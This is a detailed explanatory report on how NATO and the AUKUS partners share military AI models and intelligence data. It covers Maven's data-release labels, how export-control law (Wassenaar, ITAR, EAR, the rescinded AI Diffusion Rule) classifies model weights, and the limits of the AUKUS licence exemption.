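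Two countries that buy the same software do not automatically share data. If Sweden and the Netherlands each ran a copy of Maven, neither would see the other's reports until someone sent them or linked the systems. But Germany can supply reports to NATO's installation without owning Maven.

A common product makes applications easier to share. David writes in NITECH that NATO can share them across the alliance and with American combatant commands, many of which have used Maven for several years. NATO staff had built about 50 applications by mid-2026. An officer in Brunssum who builds a tool for tracking fuel could send it to the American command in Stuttgart, and engineers there would have much less to rewrite than if they used a different platform. The recipient gets a model's weights only if the tool includes them.

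### How a state limits the release of its data

A state that gives NATO intelligence can attach a caveat, which limits who may see the intelligence or how they may use it. Lieutenant Colonel Ash Lubecke, Task Force Maven's chief of AI, told AFCEA that NATO staff build these conditions into the system. For example, a state may supply a commercial satellite image marked "not for targeting". Lubecke can tag the image's metadata, the descriptive information attached to the file, so that the image does not appear in the applications staff use to choose targets. Previously, an officer had to notice the marking and remember to obey it.

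NATO has standards for such tags. STANAG 4774 sets the format of a label, and STANAG 4778 covers how software attaches the label to the data. David says the system complies with both, according to *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO* (Rozouvan, 2026). A label might state that a report is secret and that only Germany, France, the Netherlands and Poland may read it. Lubecke describes the protection as cryptographically bound to the data. Software commonly does this with a digital signature calculated from the report and the label together. If someone adds Spain to the list, the signature no longer matches and the software can reject the file.

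Labels are harder to apply when staff combine sources. Suppose a summary draws on three reports. All 32 members may read the first. Germany, France, the Netherlands and Poland may read the second, and France, Poland and the United States may read the third. Only France and Poland may read all three, so only they should receive the full summary. The other 30 members need a version without the material they may not read, and somebody has to write it or check that the software has produced it correctly.

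A language model can make this problem worse because it may blend restricted and unrestricted reports into one paragraph. The safest method is to apply the labels before the model reads anything. If an Italian officer asks a question, the system should pass the model only reports that Italy may see. Lubecke acknowledged that running language models over large sets of data without such a framework could compromise states' control of their information. He contrasted Maven with databases that are protected only at the perimeter, where anyone who gets in can reach everything. Public accounts do not explain how Maven labels a summary that the model wrote earlier for someone else.

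Restrictions also give users different versions of the common picture. If Poland withholds its drone report from Italy, an Italian officer will see the eight tanks on the German satellite image, while a Polish officer beside him sees all twelve. Both may think they have the complete picture. A commander can reduce this confusion by asking Poland to release the report more widely, or by having the system warn users that it has hidden something, although even a warning can reveal that a secret source exists.

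The supplying state still has to trust NATO. An officer who is allowed to read a report can repeat it to a colleague who is not, and a NATO employee who enters the wrong tag can expose a report to thousands of users. However, Poland can withdraw data from this system more easily than Australia can withdraw its recordings from a shared sonar model, as long as the language models are not trained on the reports. If NATO deletes a Polish report, the model can no longer find it, though old summaries may still repeat its contents. Gustave's slides describe models that extract information from reports in response to prompts, which is consistent with using the reports without training on them. A caveat could forbid training just as it forbids targeting, but NATO has not said whether it offers such a caveat.

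### More users than AUKUS, possibly fewer copies

NATO can add a user by opening an account, while the AUKUS partners must copy a sonar model's weights to each aircraft that runs it offline. An attacker who steals a NATO user's password can see what that user is allowed to see until NATO closes the account, but does not normally get the weights. NATO's system may therefore have far more users than the AUKUS one and fewer copies of its models. This is an inference from the design, because neither NATO nor the AUKUS governments have published how many copies they hold. NATO probably has backups and may have separate installations for exercises.

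Attackers could also gain different things from these systems. A stolen sonar model would give them a working submarine detector. A stolen copy of Llama is worth very little, but the reports it processes at SHAPE could expose the sources and weaknesses of many countries. NATO's more specialised models, such as those that search satellite images, fall in between. Their makers sell them and do not usually give the weights away, so NATO has to protect the weights for the companies' sake as well as its own.

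Purchases by individual states would narrow the difference in the number of copies. If ten members installed their own versions of Maven and loaded the same image model into each, they would hold at least ten copies in addition to NATO's. According to AFCEA, David's team hopes to offer its ontology and data integration to the rest of the alliance. This could help those versions work together, but it would not by itself require NATO to hand over any model weights.

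### Other NATO routes

NATO adopted its first AI strategy in October 2021, which committed it to integrating AI into its defence systems and using it responsibly, according to HotNews.ro's *NATO cumpără un sistem militar bazat de tehnologii de AI*. It revised the strategy in 2024. Such a strategy can make models easier to share if it leads to common tests. Gustave's overview of NATO's AI policy includes a certification framework. If Norway accepted a certificate based on tests in Italy, it could adopt an Italian model without repeating all of them, though it would still need the weights or hosted access.

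Common standards let a state share results while keeping its own system. At an experiment called FUSE in Latvia in October 2026, NATO tested ways to connect national systems without requiring members to buy the same equipment, according to IBTimes UK's *NATO Is Testing AI To Speed up Targeting*. The French company Thales linked Hexaforce, its rival to Maven, to Palantir's software using a Mistral model as an intermediary, according to the Adevărul column. Such a connection could let a French headquarters exchange reports with SHAPE while leaving its own models in France. NATO called the event an experiment and did not present it as a purchase, so it is too early to say that members have this capability.

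For some sensors, the alliance receives only finished outputs. Breaking Defense's *NATO investing 728m in new space capabilities including a new data lake* (2025) describes a space surveillance programme, APSS, that was due to deliver finished intelligence products to a shared archive, which could supply Maven. UNITED24 Media's *NATO builds classified cloud to fuse Ukraine's battlefield data* reports a NATO official's description of a broader version of this plan, in which members buy their own sensors and jointly fund a "common data layer".

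NATO bought Maven for its own commands, but its counter-drone marketplace lets each member state place its own orders under framework contracts that NATO has negotiated. NATO launched the marketplace on 5 November to speed up purchases (NATO, 2026). UA.News' *NATO launches marketplace with 16 counter-drone systems* (2026) reports that NCIA has selected 16 systems from five companies, which member states can order without separate tenders. A state that buys through the marketplace gets equipment it can use without SHAPE. If that equipment includes a model for recognising drones, the weights may come with it, and each new buyer then adds another set of copies.

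## When an AI model counts as a controlled export

A British company that sells NATO members a model for recognising drones needs to know whether it requires an export licence. The international list of military items has entries for missiles but none for AI models, so the company has to work out whether its model falls under one of two older categories, software or technology. Governments wrote the tests for both with weapons and blueprints in mind, and for some models two careful officials could reach opposite answers.

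### Software, technology and the test for each

Most Western arms export controls follow the lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that includes the three AUKUS partners and most NATO members. The lists have no legal force in a state until it writes them into national law. In the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Munitions List* (2022), entry ML21 covers software and ML22 covers technology. The members have since amended their lists, most recently in December 2025, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists*. The UK government's *UK Strategic Export Control List* (2025), from the same month, still has both entries and the same tests.

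ML21 mainly covers software "specially designed or modified" for developing, producing, operating or maintaining listed military equipment. It also covers software that lets ordinary equipment do the job of a listed item, such as a program that turns a commercial laptop into a military sonar processor. The Wassenaar Arrangement does not define "specially designed", and a note to its list gives undefined terms their dictionary meaning. National officials therefore have wide discretion, and Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI reports that some states apply the phrase more strictly than others. American law defines the phrase in section 120.41 of ITAR. Broadly, the definition covers software made for use with a military item but excludes software that its maker developed for both military and civilian items.

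Technology means specific information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. ML22 covers it only if it is "required" for a listed item, and the Wassenaar Arrangement limits this to the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or exceeding the controlled performance levels, characteristics or functions". Suppose a torpedo manual explains how the guidance system tells a ship from a decoy, and also how to repaint the casing. Only the guidance chapter is peculiarly responsible for the torpedo's military performance, since the painting instructions would apply to any metal used in seawater. The guidance chapter remains controlled even if it also has civilian uses, such as finding fish.

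Model weights do not fit neatly into either category, software or technology. The British list defines a program as a sequence of instructions, and a file of ten million numbers contains no instructions. On its own, the file looks more like technology, and the UK government's examples of technology include "models, formulae, algorithms, tables". Once an engineer packages the weights with the code that runs them, they form a working program, which looks like software. The word "models" does not settle the matter, because it has also been in the American definition of technology since at least 1996, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), long before anyone exported an AI model like today's.

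ITAR uses three categories. A *defense article* is an item on the US Munitions List, such as a torpedo. *Technical data* is information required to design, build, operate, repair or modify a defense article, and it includes software directly related to one. A *defense service* is help that an American gives a foreign person with a defense article, and it can need approval even if no file is transferred. Friling Law's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* argues that model weights, training data and source code can all be technical data, depending on what they contain. The firm sells compliance advice, so its opinion may lean towards caution. An exporter can get an official ruling on whether ITAR applies by asking the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination.

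Export controls generally exempt public information. Under the Wassenaar definition, technology or software is in the public domain if its owner has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Copyright does not count as such a restriction. But the munitions list includes the exemption only in its entry for technology, so published military software is not clearly exempt. ITAR's exemption is narrower than the EAR's, as Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains. ITAR requires publication through particular channels, such as bookshops, public libraries or university research that scientists ordinarily publish.

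Even an unlisted model may need a licence because of where it is going. According to SIPRI, "catch-all" controls cover unlisted exports for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and for military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. A language model for the Norwegian army would not trigger them, but the same model might if the exporter knew that a Norwegian dealer planned to send it to an embargoed state. The US Commerce Department can also write to a company to require a licence for exports that carry an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China.

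### Five models and data sets

A sonar classifier trained on classified recordings is the clearest case of a controlled export. Its makers chose the recordings, labels and alert threshold to help patrol crews find submarines, and it has no other use. It is software for operating a listed item if it runs on the aircraft's military equipment, and it gives an ordinary laptop a military function if it runs there instead. Sending only the weights and calling them technology would not avoid the controls, because the weights are what let the classifier distinguish a submarine from a trawler, so they pass the "required" test too. Secrecy laws would also restrict the file, even if the export list did not.

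Officials could disagree about a classifier that marine biologists had trained on the same recordings from the navy's buoys to count whales. The biologists did not design it for military use, which suggests that it is not controlled software. But someone with the weights might be able to work out how faint a sound the buoys can pick up. A cautious authority could treat that as information about a military sensor, while another might argue that counting whales has nothing to do with a buoy's military performance.

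The labelled data set behind the submarine classifier contains no program, so it must count as technology or fall under another entry. Brockmann argues that raw data do not inherently enable anything, but that selecting and labelling them builds the future model's purpose into them. An engineer cannot train a model to recognise the sound of a submarine without the submarine recordings and their labels. The whale recordings reduce false alarms, but a foreign navy could get similar ones from a university. An exporter could therefore argue that only the submarine recordings are "required", and send the whale recordings without a licence.

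That argument may fail under ITAR. Friling Law considers a data set of any file type controlled if it reflects the performance of a system on the US Munitions List. Even the whale recordings could be controlled if they came from a secret buoy and showed its range. On this view, removing the labels would not exempt the data.

The data set could also fall under entry ML17.f, which covers military "libraries". The Wassenaar Arrangement defines these as collections of technical information, "reference to which may enhance the performance of relevant systems". A table of engine frequencies that sonar operators consult on patrol clearly fits. Training data are harder to classify, because engineers use them only to build the model. An official could count training as reference to a library, or could decide that it doesn't count because the finished sonar refers only to its weights.

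A general language model bought off the shelf is usually not on the munitions list, because its maker designed it to draft emails and summarise documents for anyone, and it is not peculiarly responsible for the performance of any particular weapon. Selling it to an army does not change this, since both tests concern the item and not the customer. Brockmann says that export controls could not cover every widely applicable model without seriously disrupting AI development and trade. He accepts that such models can therefore end up in sensitive military systems without having been on any list.

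If a contractor builds the language model into a command system, however, the complete system would probably need a licence, because ML21 separately covers software specially designed for military command, communications and intelligence. The model could remain uncontrolled when sold by itself, just as an ordinary diesel engine doesn't become a weapon because an armoured vehicle uses one.

If the contractor then fine-tunes the model to rank targets, it has modified the software for a military purpose, and most authorities would probably control the result. The ML21 paragraph on command software covers only what is "specially designed", without the words "or modified", but other paragraphs of ML21 cover modified software. Britain has also added ML21.d, which covers any other software "specially designed or modified for military use" and has no equivalent in the 2022 Wassenaar list. An exporter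 would therefore have a weak case for arguing that a language model is exempt because it was designed for something else.

Small changes are harder to judge. Suppose the contractor fine-tunes the model only on military abbreviations, so that it can summarise emails about spare parts. A British official could reasonably apply ML21.d, but in a state that has adopted only the Wassenaar paragraphs, the exporter could argue that the model needs no licence because it does not operate any listed equipment. If the contractor instead leaves the weights unchanged and writes ten pages of instructions telling the model how to rank targets, the instructions may themselves be controlled technology.

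The way engineers store the changes may also matter. If they keep them in a separate adapter file, the exporter can argue that only the adapter is required for targeting. It could then send the ordinary model without a licence and apply for one only for the adapter. If they merge the adapter into the model, the military changes are spread across the whole file and the exporter can no longer separate out an uncontrolled part. The American company would also need to watch what its staff do, because Friling Law would count helping British engineers fine-tune the model for targeting as a possible defense service, even if the staff only gave advice in a video call.

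An open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, will usually be in the public domain, but it may not be if its licence limits who can receive it. Meta's licence for Llama, for example, sets conditions on use and redistribution. An official could treat these as ordinary copyright terms, which do not affect the public-domain exemption, or as restrictions on dissemination, which do. In most cases the choice will not matter, because a general model does not meet the other tests for control.

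A company cannot escape ITAR by posting its military targeting model on a public website, since Friling Law warns that improper disclosure may itself be a violation. An open-weight model's exemption also does not cover a private version. If a defence ministry downloads Llama, fine-tunes it on secret target lists and keeps the new weights private, those weights are unpublished, and the ministry has to classify them afresh for export control.

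Brockmann recommends that governments publish guidance on when models and data meet the two tests. This would help with the whale recordings and the spare-parts emails, where the facts are clear but the wording is hard to apply.

### Sending, showing and answering

Sending weights abroad is the simplest act to classify. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree that national law should allow controls on listed software and technology however they are transferred, including by electronic media, fax or telephone. An American company that emails the 40-megabyte sonar model to Canberra has exported it, just as if it had mailed a disk.

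Showing a model's weights to a foreign colleague in the United States can be a deemed export. The EAR's rules on deemed exports exclude software in the form that a computer runs. An American company may therefore need a licence before a foreign engineer can work with its weights if it classifies them as technology, but may not need one if it treats the same file as part of a finished program. This argument is harder to make under ITAR because its definition of technical data includes software. According to Friling Law, access to a code repository or a shared debugging session may be enough for a deemed export under ITAR, even if the employee has lawful immigration status.

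Hosted access is harder to classify, as when an Australian analyst queries a model that an American provider runs on a server in Virginia. BIS dealt with services of this type in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Mayer Brown, BIS has consistently held that remote access to cloud software is not an export if the provider does not transfer technology or source code. Under that reasoning, the American provider has rented out the use of a machine, but it would be exporting the weights if it let the analyst download them.

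The opinions are still on BIS's website, and companies have relied on them widely, but they are only the bureau's interpretation of its own regulations. The Commerce Department departed from that interpretation in June 2026, when its order on Anthropic's models treated access as an export. The opinions also do not bind the State Department, which runs ITAR. If the server in Virginia hosted the submarine classifier and the analyst used it on a patrol, the State Department could see the provider as helping a foreign force operate a defense article, which would make the hosting a defense service. The provider could answer that it supplies only alerts and that nobody in Australia receives the article.

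Congress has considered giving the Commerce Department clearer power to control remote access. Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act* describes a bill that would extend export controls to cases where a foreign person uses a network connection to access an item under American jurisdiction. The House passed the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) on 12 January 2026. The vote was 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and the bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill from December 2025. Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers over China's access to AI* reported in mid-November 2026 that the bill had still not passed the Senate. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

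Mayer Brown sees the bill as evidence that the department currently lacks this power. That reading is fair but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already claims.

BIS has meanwhile restricted some remote access without the bill. On 19 November 2026 it published a rule on advanced chips in foreign data centres, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to ship such chips if it knows that the data centre will give more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Twelve million units is about 760 high-end chips, based on the equivalence in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. A data centre that was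 already providing this much access when the rule took effect must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue, and a recipient of chips that later starts providing it needs one too.

The rule covers remote access for training or supplying models that go to those companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). But it would not stop a Chinese user from querying an American model on a server in London, and it is even less relevant to an Australian crew's use of a hosted sonar model.

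### When the answer itself is controlled

A model's answer can need an export licence even if access to the model does not. Whether information counts as technical data depends on what it is for, regardless of whether a person or a machine wrote it. An alert that a submarine is probably near Jervis Bay may well be secret, but it is unlikely to be technical data because it does not help anyone build or repair a weapon. A language model's explanation of how to make a torpedo's guidance system ignore decoys probably is technical data.

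The Law Reform Institute, an American policy group, tested whether this happens in practice. Just Security reports that the institute worked with an ITAR expert and asked publicly available models from four leading American developers about several categories of military equipment. Every model produced information that was probably controlled in at least one category. The testers asked directly, without trying to get around the models' safeguards. They did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, and they kept the categories secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the test. People who took part in the work wrote the Just Security article and use the test to argue for government action. Still, the result shows that the problem is more than hypothetical, and newer models are likely to contain more information.

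The paper gives several reasons to doubt that a developer can treat a model's answers as public because the model learned from public websites. A model can combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has published. Some websites may satisfy the EAR's test for published information but not ITAR's. And an answer to one person is not a publication, even if anyone could have asked the same question.

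It is also unclear who has exported the information. The foreign user receives it and so cannot be the exporter. Just Security concludes that responsibility most plausibly falls on the company that developed the model and gave the user access, at least when it keeps the weights. Civil liability under the export rules does not depend on intent, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model. But the company cannot easily comply. Whether it needs a licence depends on the user's nationality and location, which the user can misstate, and on a technical judgement that may take an expert hours.

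A military customer makes this easier in some ways. NATO knows who its users are, and it can use data labels to keep an American radar manual out of an answer to an officer who isn't allowed to read it. The labels don't help when the answer comes from the model's training, because there is no document to label. When NATO runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the developer is not involved in the exchange, and the article does not cover that situation.

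### A threshold of 10²⁶ operations

The United States briefly had a rule written specifically for model weights. BIS released the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It created entry 4E091 for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computational operations. The "E" means that, of the two categories, BIS put these weights under technology. According to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025), BIS defined a weight as a numerical parameter that helps determine a model's outputs.

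BIS used the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough measure of what the model could do. An exporter could calculate it without deciding what the model was for. Perkins Coie estimated that the threshold of 10²⁶ operations was about double the computation behind the most advanced models of the time, so the entry covered no existing model when it appeared.

The threshold had little to do with military value. Suppose a sonar classifier needs three billion operations to learn from one recording, and engineers run a million recordings through it 100 times. Training then takes 3 × 10⁹ × 10⁶ × 100 = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations, and the threshold was more than 300 million times higher. The classifier would still need a licence as a military item. The new entry targeted very large general models, which the older tests mostly don't cover.

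Open-weight models were exempt, and so were closed models no more powerful than the best open one. If a company trained an open model further and kept the result private, the new model came under control once the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or 25 per cent of the total, whichever was higher. If the total was 2 × 10²⁶, for example, the company could use up to 5 × 10²⁵ on extra training before it needed a licence. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less, so an army could have adapted a large open model for targeting without reaching the limit, though the military lists would still have applied.

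The licence requirement applied worldwide, with an exception for 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. An organisation based in one of them could receive the weights without a licence if it stored them in a facility that met American rules on physical, cyber and personnel security.

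The rule would have favoured all the AUKUS partners but divided NATO. Only 12 of the 18 favoured countries belong to the alliance. Apart from the United States, the other 19 members, including Poland, Estonia and Turkey, were not covered by the exception. BIS would have reviewed applications for organisations based in those countries with a presumption of denial. A Dutch ministry could have held the weights of a powerful American model, while its Polish counterpart would probably have had to rely on hosted access. The rule also covered weights that foreign companies produced with advanced chips subject to American export controls. A French company that trained a large enough closed model on such chips in France would have had to follow American rules when sending the weights to Warsaw.

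None of this took effect in practice. BIS had given exporters 120 days to comply, until 15 May 2025. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that in that month, under the Trump administration, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The rule remained in the regulations for another year and a half. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) reports that the chip rule of November 2026 rescinded it. Jones Day describes the change a little more narrowly, as the removal of the worldwide licensing framework. On either account, the general licence requirement for weights has gone, but a careful exporter would still check whether any part of entry 4E091 remains on the current list.

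### What governs weights now

In December 2026, an American company sending weights to an ally has to go back to the older tests. If the model is directly related to a defense article, ITAR applies, however small the model is. If not, the company must check whether the weights are required for, or specially designed for, an item on the Commerce Department's list. A general model often meets neither test and needs no licence for Britain or Poland, as long as the company does not know of a prohibited end use and the department has not sent it a letter requiring a licence. A British company follows the same steps with the British list, including ML21.d.

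This leaves the largest general models with fewer standing controls than a modest sonar classifier. BIS could change that by publishing a new entry. Mayer Brown suggests it could go in 0Y521, a holding category in the EAR, once officials have identified the technical features that concern them. Brockmann proposes that governments name the uses that worry them most, such as fully autonomous weapons, and add entries for sensitive technologies such as facial recognition. A company could more easily apply an entry based on technical features, because it can measure its own model. An entry based on use would address the danger more directly, but the company would have to know what its customer intends to do.

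## When a recipient needs permission to pass a model on

Under ITAR, a company normally needs a licence from the US State Department to send a military AI model abroad, and the foreign recipient needs American permission before passing it to anyone else. The AUKUS exemption lifts both requirements for many military items, as long as they stay among approved parties in the three countries. Most NATO members have no similar exemption. The AUKUS exemption has exclusions, and one of them probably covers the submarine-detection algorithms, the partners' best-documented AI project.

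### Who can use the AUKUS exemption

The exemption allows military equipment, technical data and services to move without a licence if the transfer meets five conditions. It took effect on 1 September 2024 under an interim rule (State Department, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, 2024). Its present text comes from a final rule of 30 December 2025 (State Department, *International Traffic in Arms Regulations*, 2025).

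The item has to go to, or move within, the physical territory of Australia, the United Kingdom or the United States. An American company can send a model to a British squadron in Scotland, but not to the same squadron on exercise in Norway.

The exemption applies only if everyone in the transaction qualifies. National government departments in all three countries qualify automatically, as do American companies that have registered with the State Department and remain eligible for licences. Other British and Australian organisations must become Authorized Users by accepting American compliance terms and passing a review by the governments. More than 700 had done so by the end of 2025. If an Australian shipbuilder wants a small local company to label American sonar recordings, it cannot use the exemption until that company becomes an Authorized User.

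The transfer must also be worth too little to require notice to Congress. When the exemption began, the thresholds for close allies were $25 million for major defence equipment and $100 million for other military items. The State Department counts each shipment separately, so a $300 million order for these other items could qualify if it went in four shipments of $75 million. A model is harder to value. A company may have spent $150 million on training yet be able to make another copy for almost nothing, and the rule does not specify which figure counts. The same condition rules out making "significant military equipment" abroad. This is a class of especially important items, most of which the US Munitions List marks with an asterisk.

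The sender must tell the recipient that American export law still applies to the item. The item also must not be on the Excluded Technology List.

A transfer that meets all five conditions is exempt only from ITAR's licence requirement. Classified items can use the exemption, but both sides must still follow their countries' security rules. For items under the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Revisions for Australia, United Kingdom, United States (AUKUS) Enhanced Trilateral* (2024) also removed certain licence requirements for Australia and Britain.

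Companies complained that the exemption applied only within the three countries, even though those countries' forces often need contractors where they are deployed. The State Department replied that Congress had set that limit. In December 2025, however, the department added a separate exemption for supporting the three armed forces. Eligible parties can now transfer a military item to each other outside the three countries to support those forces on site, or to send the item back afterwards. A contractor must have a contract with the force and be embedded in it or work alongside it.

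The item must originally have left the United States under a licence or "other approval". An item that left under the AUKUS exemption probably meets this test, since in 2024 the State Department described an exemption as a type of other approval. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that items on the Excluded Technology List are ineligible here too.

### What the Excluded Technology List covers

The State Department's August 2024 list has 28 entries, and none mentions AI, machine learning or model weights. Most cover a type of equipment and its "directly related" technical data. Under ITAR, technical data includes software, so a model is on the list if it belongs to a listed system. The entries below are the most likely to cover AI.

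| Entry | What the exemption does not cover | A model it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| XI(a)(1)(i)–(ii) | Sonar that identifies submarines, ships or mines, whether classified or not | A submarine classifier |
| XI(b) | Classified systems for gathering intelligence from radio and radar signals | A model that recognises a warship by its radar pulses |
| XI(a)(4)(i) and (iii) | Classified equipment for detecting or jamming enemy signals | A model that chooses how to jam an unfamiliar radar |
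| Items marked "MT" | Missile technology, except certain drone flight controls | A guidance model for a long-range missile |
| XX(d) | Design and production know-how for crewed submarines, and for parts used only in them, in classified payloads or in classified methods of hiding undersea drones | A model trained to design quieter hulls |
| XXI | New items that fit no other category, unless the State Department rules that they are eligible | A military AI system unlike anything now on the munitions list |

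The sonar entry matters most for AUKUS. In the 2014 wording of the State Department's munitions list, it covers acoustic arrays that process sound in real time to detect vessels and also track, locate, classify or identify them. An array must also meet one of three technical tests. One test is operating below 20 kilohertz, a range that includes engine noise at 100 hertz. A second paragraph of the entry covers single underwater sensors that can pick out man-made tones and locate their source.

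The maker of a sonobuoy classifier could argue that separate buoys are not an "array", and that a model that returns only a score does not locate anything. These arguments are a weak basis for sending a file that nobody can take back, and a careful exporter would get a ruling first. The algorithms flown on the Australian P-8A therefore probably fall outside the exemption. The governments must have exchanged them under some other authority, such as a licence or a cooperative programme with its own legal basis, but they have not published which.

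The intelligence entry depends on wording that the State Department calls temporary. Officials realised after 2014 that exporters might read the munitions list as excluding software that analyses intelligence, so in 2015 they added "software" and the phrase "analyze and produce information from". The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2026) extended both additions to 30 August 2028. The exemption can cover unclassified software of this kind if it meets the other conditions.

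Much military autonomy is not on the Excluded Technology List. The State Department proposed an exclusion specifically for source code in May 2024, but dropped it that August. It also made an exception for drone flight controls, including those that let drones fly as a swarm. The 2014 munitions list covers radar that can tell a tank from a car, and autonomous systems that let undersea drones sense and attack together, but the Excluded Technology List includes neither. Software that lets two allied drones hunt a submarine together could therefore be shared without a licence, while the model that recognises the submarine would need one.

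The drones themselves have become harder to export. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), a revision of the munitions list that took effect that September, covers uncrewed undersea vehicles above 3,000 pounds that can operate for more than 24 hours, or 70 nautical miles, without human interaction. Because autonomy is part of this test, new software could bring a large vehicle under munitions export controls even if its hull and motor stayed the same.

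The exemption does not cover anti-tamper features developed under a Pentagon protection plan unless they are already installed in the equipment they protect. An American company could use the exemption to send a sealed sonar processor that erases its model's weights when someone opens the case, as long as no other exclusion applies, but not to send the erasing mechanism separately for a British firm to install.

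To measure the list's effect, the State Department checked three months of licence requests for Australia and Britain against it. The list made about 18 per cent of them ineligible for the exemption, and the department took 16.6 days on average to process these. The other 82 per cent could still have failed another condition. The department did not give the dates of the check. If companies were already using the exemption, they would have stopped applying for licences for most eligible items, and 18 per cent would overstate the share of the whole trade that the list affects. The figure also does not show how many of the affected items involved AI.

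### American control travels with the item

A foreign product can be subject to ITAR even if Americans only helped to make it. The State Department rejected one exporter's hope that such a product would be free of the rules. Under the terms that Authorized Users sign, military items made from technical data or services sent under the exemption remain subject to American rules on reexport and retransfer. Suppose an American engineer explains by video how to filter out the noise of merchant ships, and a British firm uses the advice to build its own sonar classifier. The firm then needs American permission to sell the classifier to Norway, even if it contains no American code, data or weights.

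The State Department has this rule because it wants a say in how foreigners use American expertise, even when no technical data changes hands. The rule also has a practical purpose, since without it a company in a fourth country could get an American design by asking a British firm to receive it, build the product and ship it on.

An American military item also stays controlled under section 120.11(c) of ITAR after someone builds it into another product, however small its share of that product. Under the EAR, American content worth up to 25 per cent of a foreign product usually does not count, but the limit is lower for some destinations, and some items count however little they are worth.

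An item sent to Britain under the exemption can go on to Australia under the same exemption if the transfer meets the same conditions. Sending it to a fourth country requires American authorisation, which the recipient, the original exporter or the manufacturer can apply for. The State Department leaves it to the British government to decide whether the item also needs a British licence.

To avoid this, a commenter proposed a general licence for reexports to NATO members and Five Eyes partners in support of AUKUS. (The Five Eyes are an intelligence partnership of the three AUKUS countries, Canada and New Zealand.) The country sending an unclassified item onward would have approved the transfer, instead of the country where the item originated. Britain could then have cleared an unclassified American-derived model for Norway by itself.

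In 2024, the State Department said it might consider a general licence for Authorized Users. In December 2025, it declined the broader proposal because Congress had meant the faster procedures to help trade among the three countries, not reexports to others. It didn't claim that Norway or New Zealand would handle the items badly. It also refused to add Canada to the exemption because the underlying law names only Britain and Australia. Canada has its own, older exemption.

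### British and Australian counterparts

American law cannot waive a British export licence, so Britain issued its own general licence for trade within AUKUS. Under the version in the UK government's *Open General Licence (AUKUS Nations)* (2025), British companies could send most military items to approved users in Australia and the United States, but had to keep records for at least four years and allow inspections. That version came into force on 2 October 2025, and the government revoked it on 8 April 2026, so an exporter would have to check which terms apply now.

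The licence's list of exclusions described sonar in almost the same words as the American munitions list. The licence also did not allow a company to send software to an AUKUS country for use in a product that would go to a country outside AUKUS. A British firm that knew its model would end up in an Australian sonar for Japan needed a separate licence from the start, even if it shipped the model only to Adelaide.

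Australia's Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 lets controlled items move to Britain and the United States without a permit in many cases. It also created offences for some transfers that Australia had not previously controlled. One covers giving controlled technology to a foreign person inside Australia. Another covers people abroad who pass on certain items that Australia supplied earlier, with exceptions for many friendly countries. American law had long controlled both kinds of transfer.

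The three countries keep separate lists of excluded technology. The State Department is trying to bring the lists closer together but does not expect them to match, because each is based on a different national control list. A model might therefore be sent from Boston to Adelaide without a permit, while sending an improved version back requires one.

### How most NATO members get permission

Most NATO members receive American military items under a commercial licence or through a government sale, in which the US government sells the item to the ally. Both normally come with a promise about onward transfer. For classified items and significant military equipment sent under a licence, the foreign recipient signs a certificate, Form DSP-83, promising not to reexport, resell or otherwise dispose of the item outside the named country, or to any other person, without the State Department's written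 approval. Transfers under the AUKUS exemption do not need this form, because the Authorized User process includes such assurances.

The Arms Export Control Act, the statute behind ITAR, requires a similar promise for government sales. The buyer may give the item only to its own officers, employees and agents, and may use it only for agreed purposes, unless the United States consents. Officials call giving the item to anyone else a *third-party transfer*. Denmark and the Netherlands needed consent for this in 2023 before they could give their F-16 fighters to Ukraine. If Denmark had bought a target-recognition model in the same way, it would need consent to send Ukraine the weights, even though it would keep its own copy.

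The Code of Federal Regulations (2022) provides for special comprehensive export authorisations for NATO, Australia, Japan and Sweden, which can cover a whole project rather than a single shipment. That would suit a model that needs an update every month, but the American exporter still has to apply, and the authorisation does not cover a partner outside the project.

American law treats an international organisation as a separate recipient from its member states. If NCIA, NATO's communications agency, bought a model through a government sale, it would promise, as a state does, not to pass the model on without American permission. Giving a copy of the weights to Estonia's defence ministry would then probably be a third-party transfer, even though Estonia belongs to NATO. An Estonian officer who uses the model while working at a NATO headquarters is a simpler case because the officer is acting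 for NATO, but the authorisation still has to cover Estonian nationals. NATO and Palantir have not disclosed which American authorisation covers Maven Smart System NATO, or whether the software falls under ITAR.

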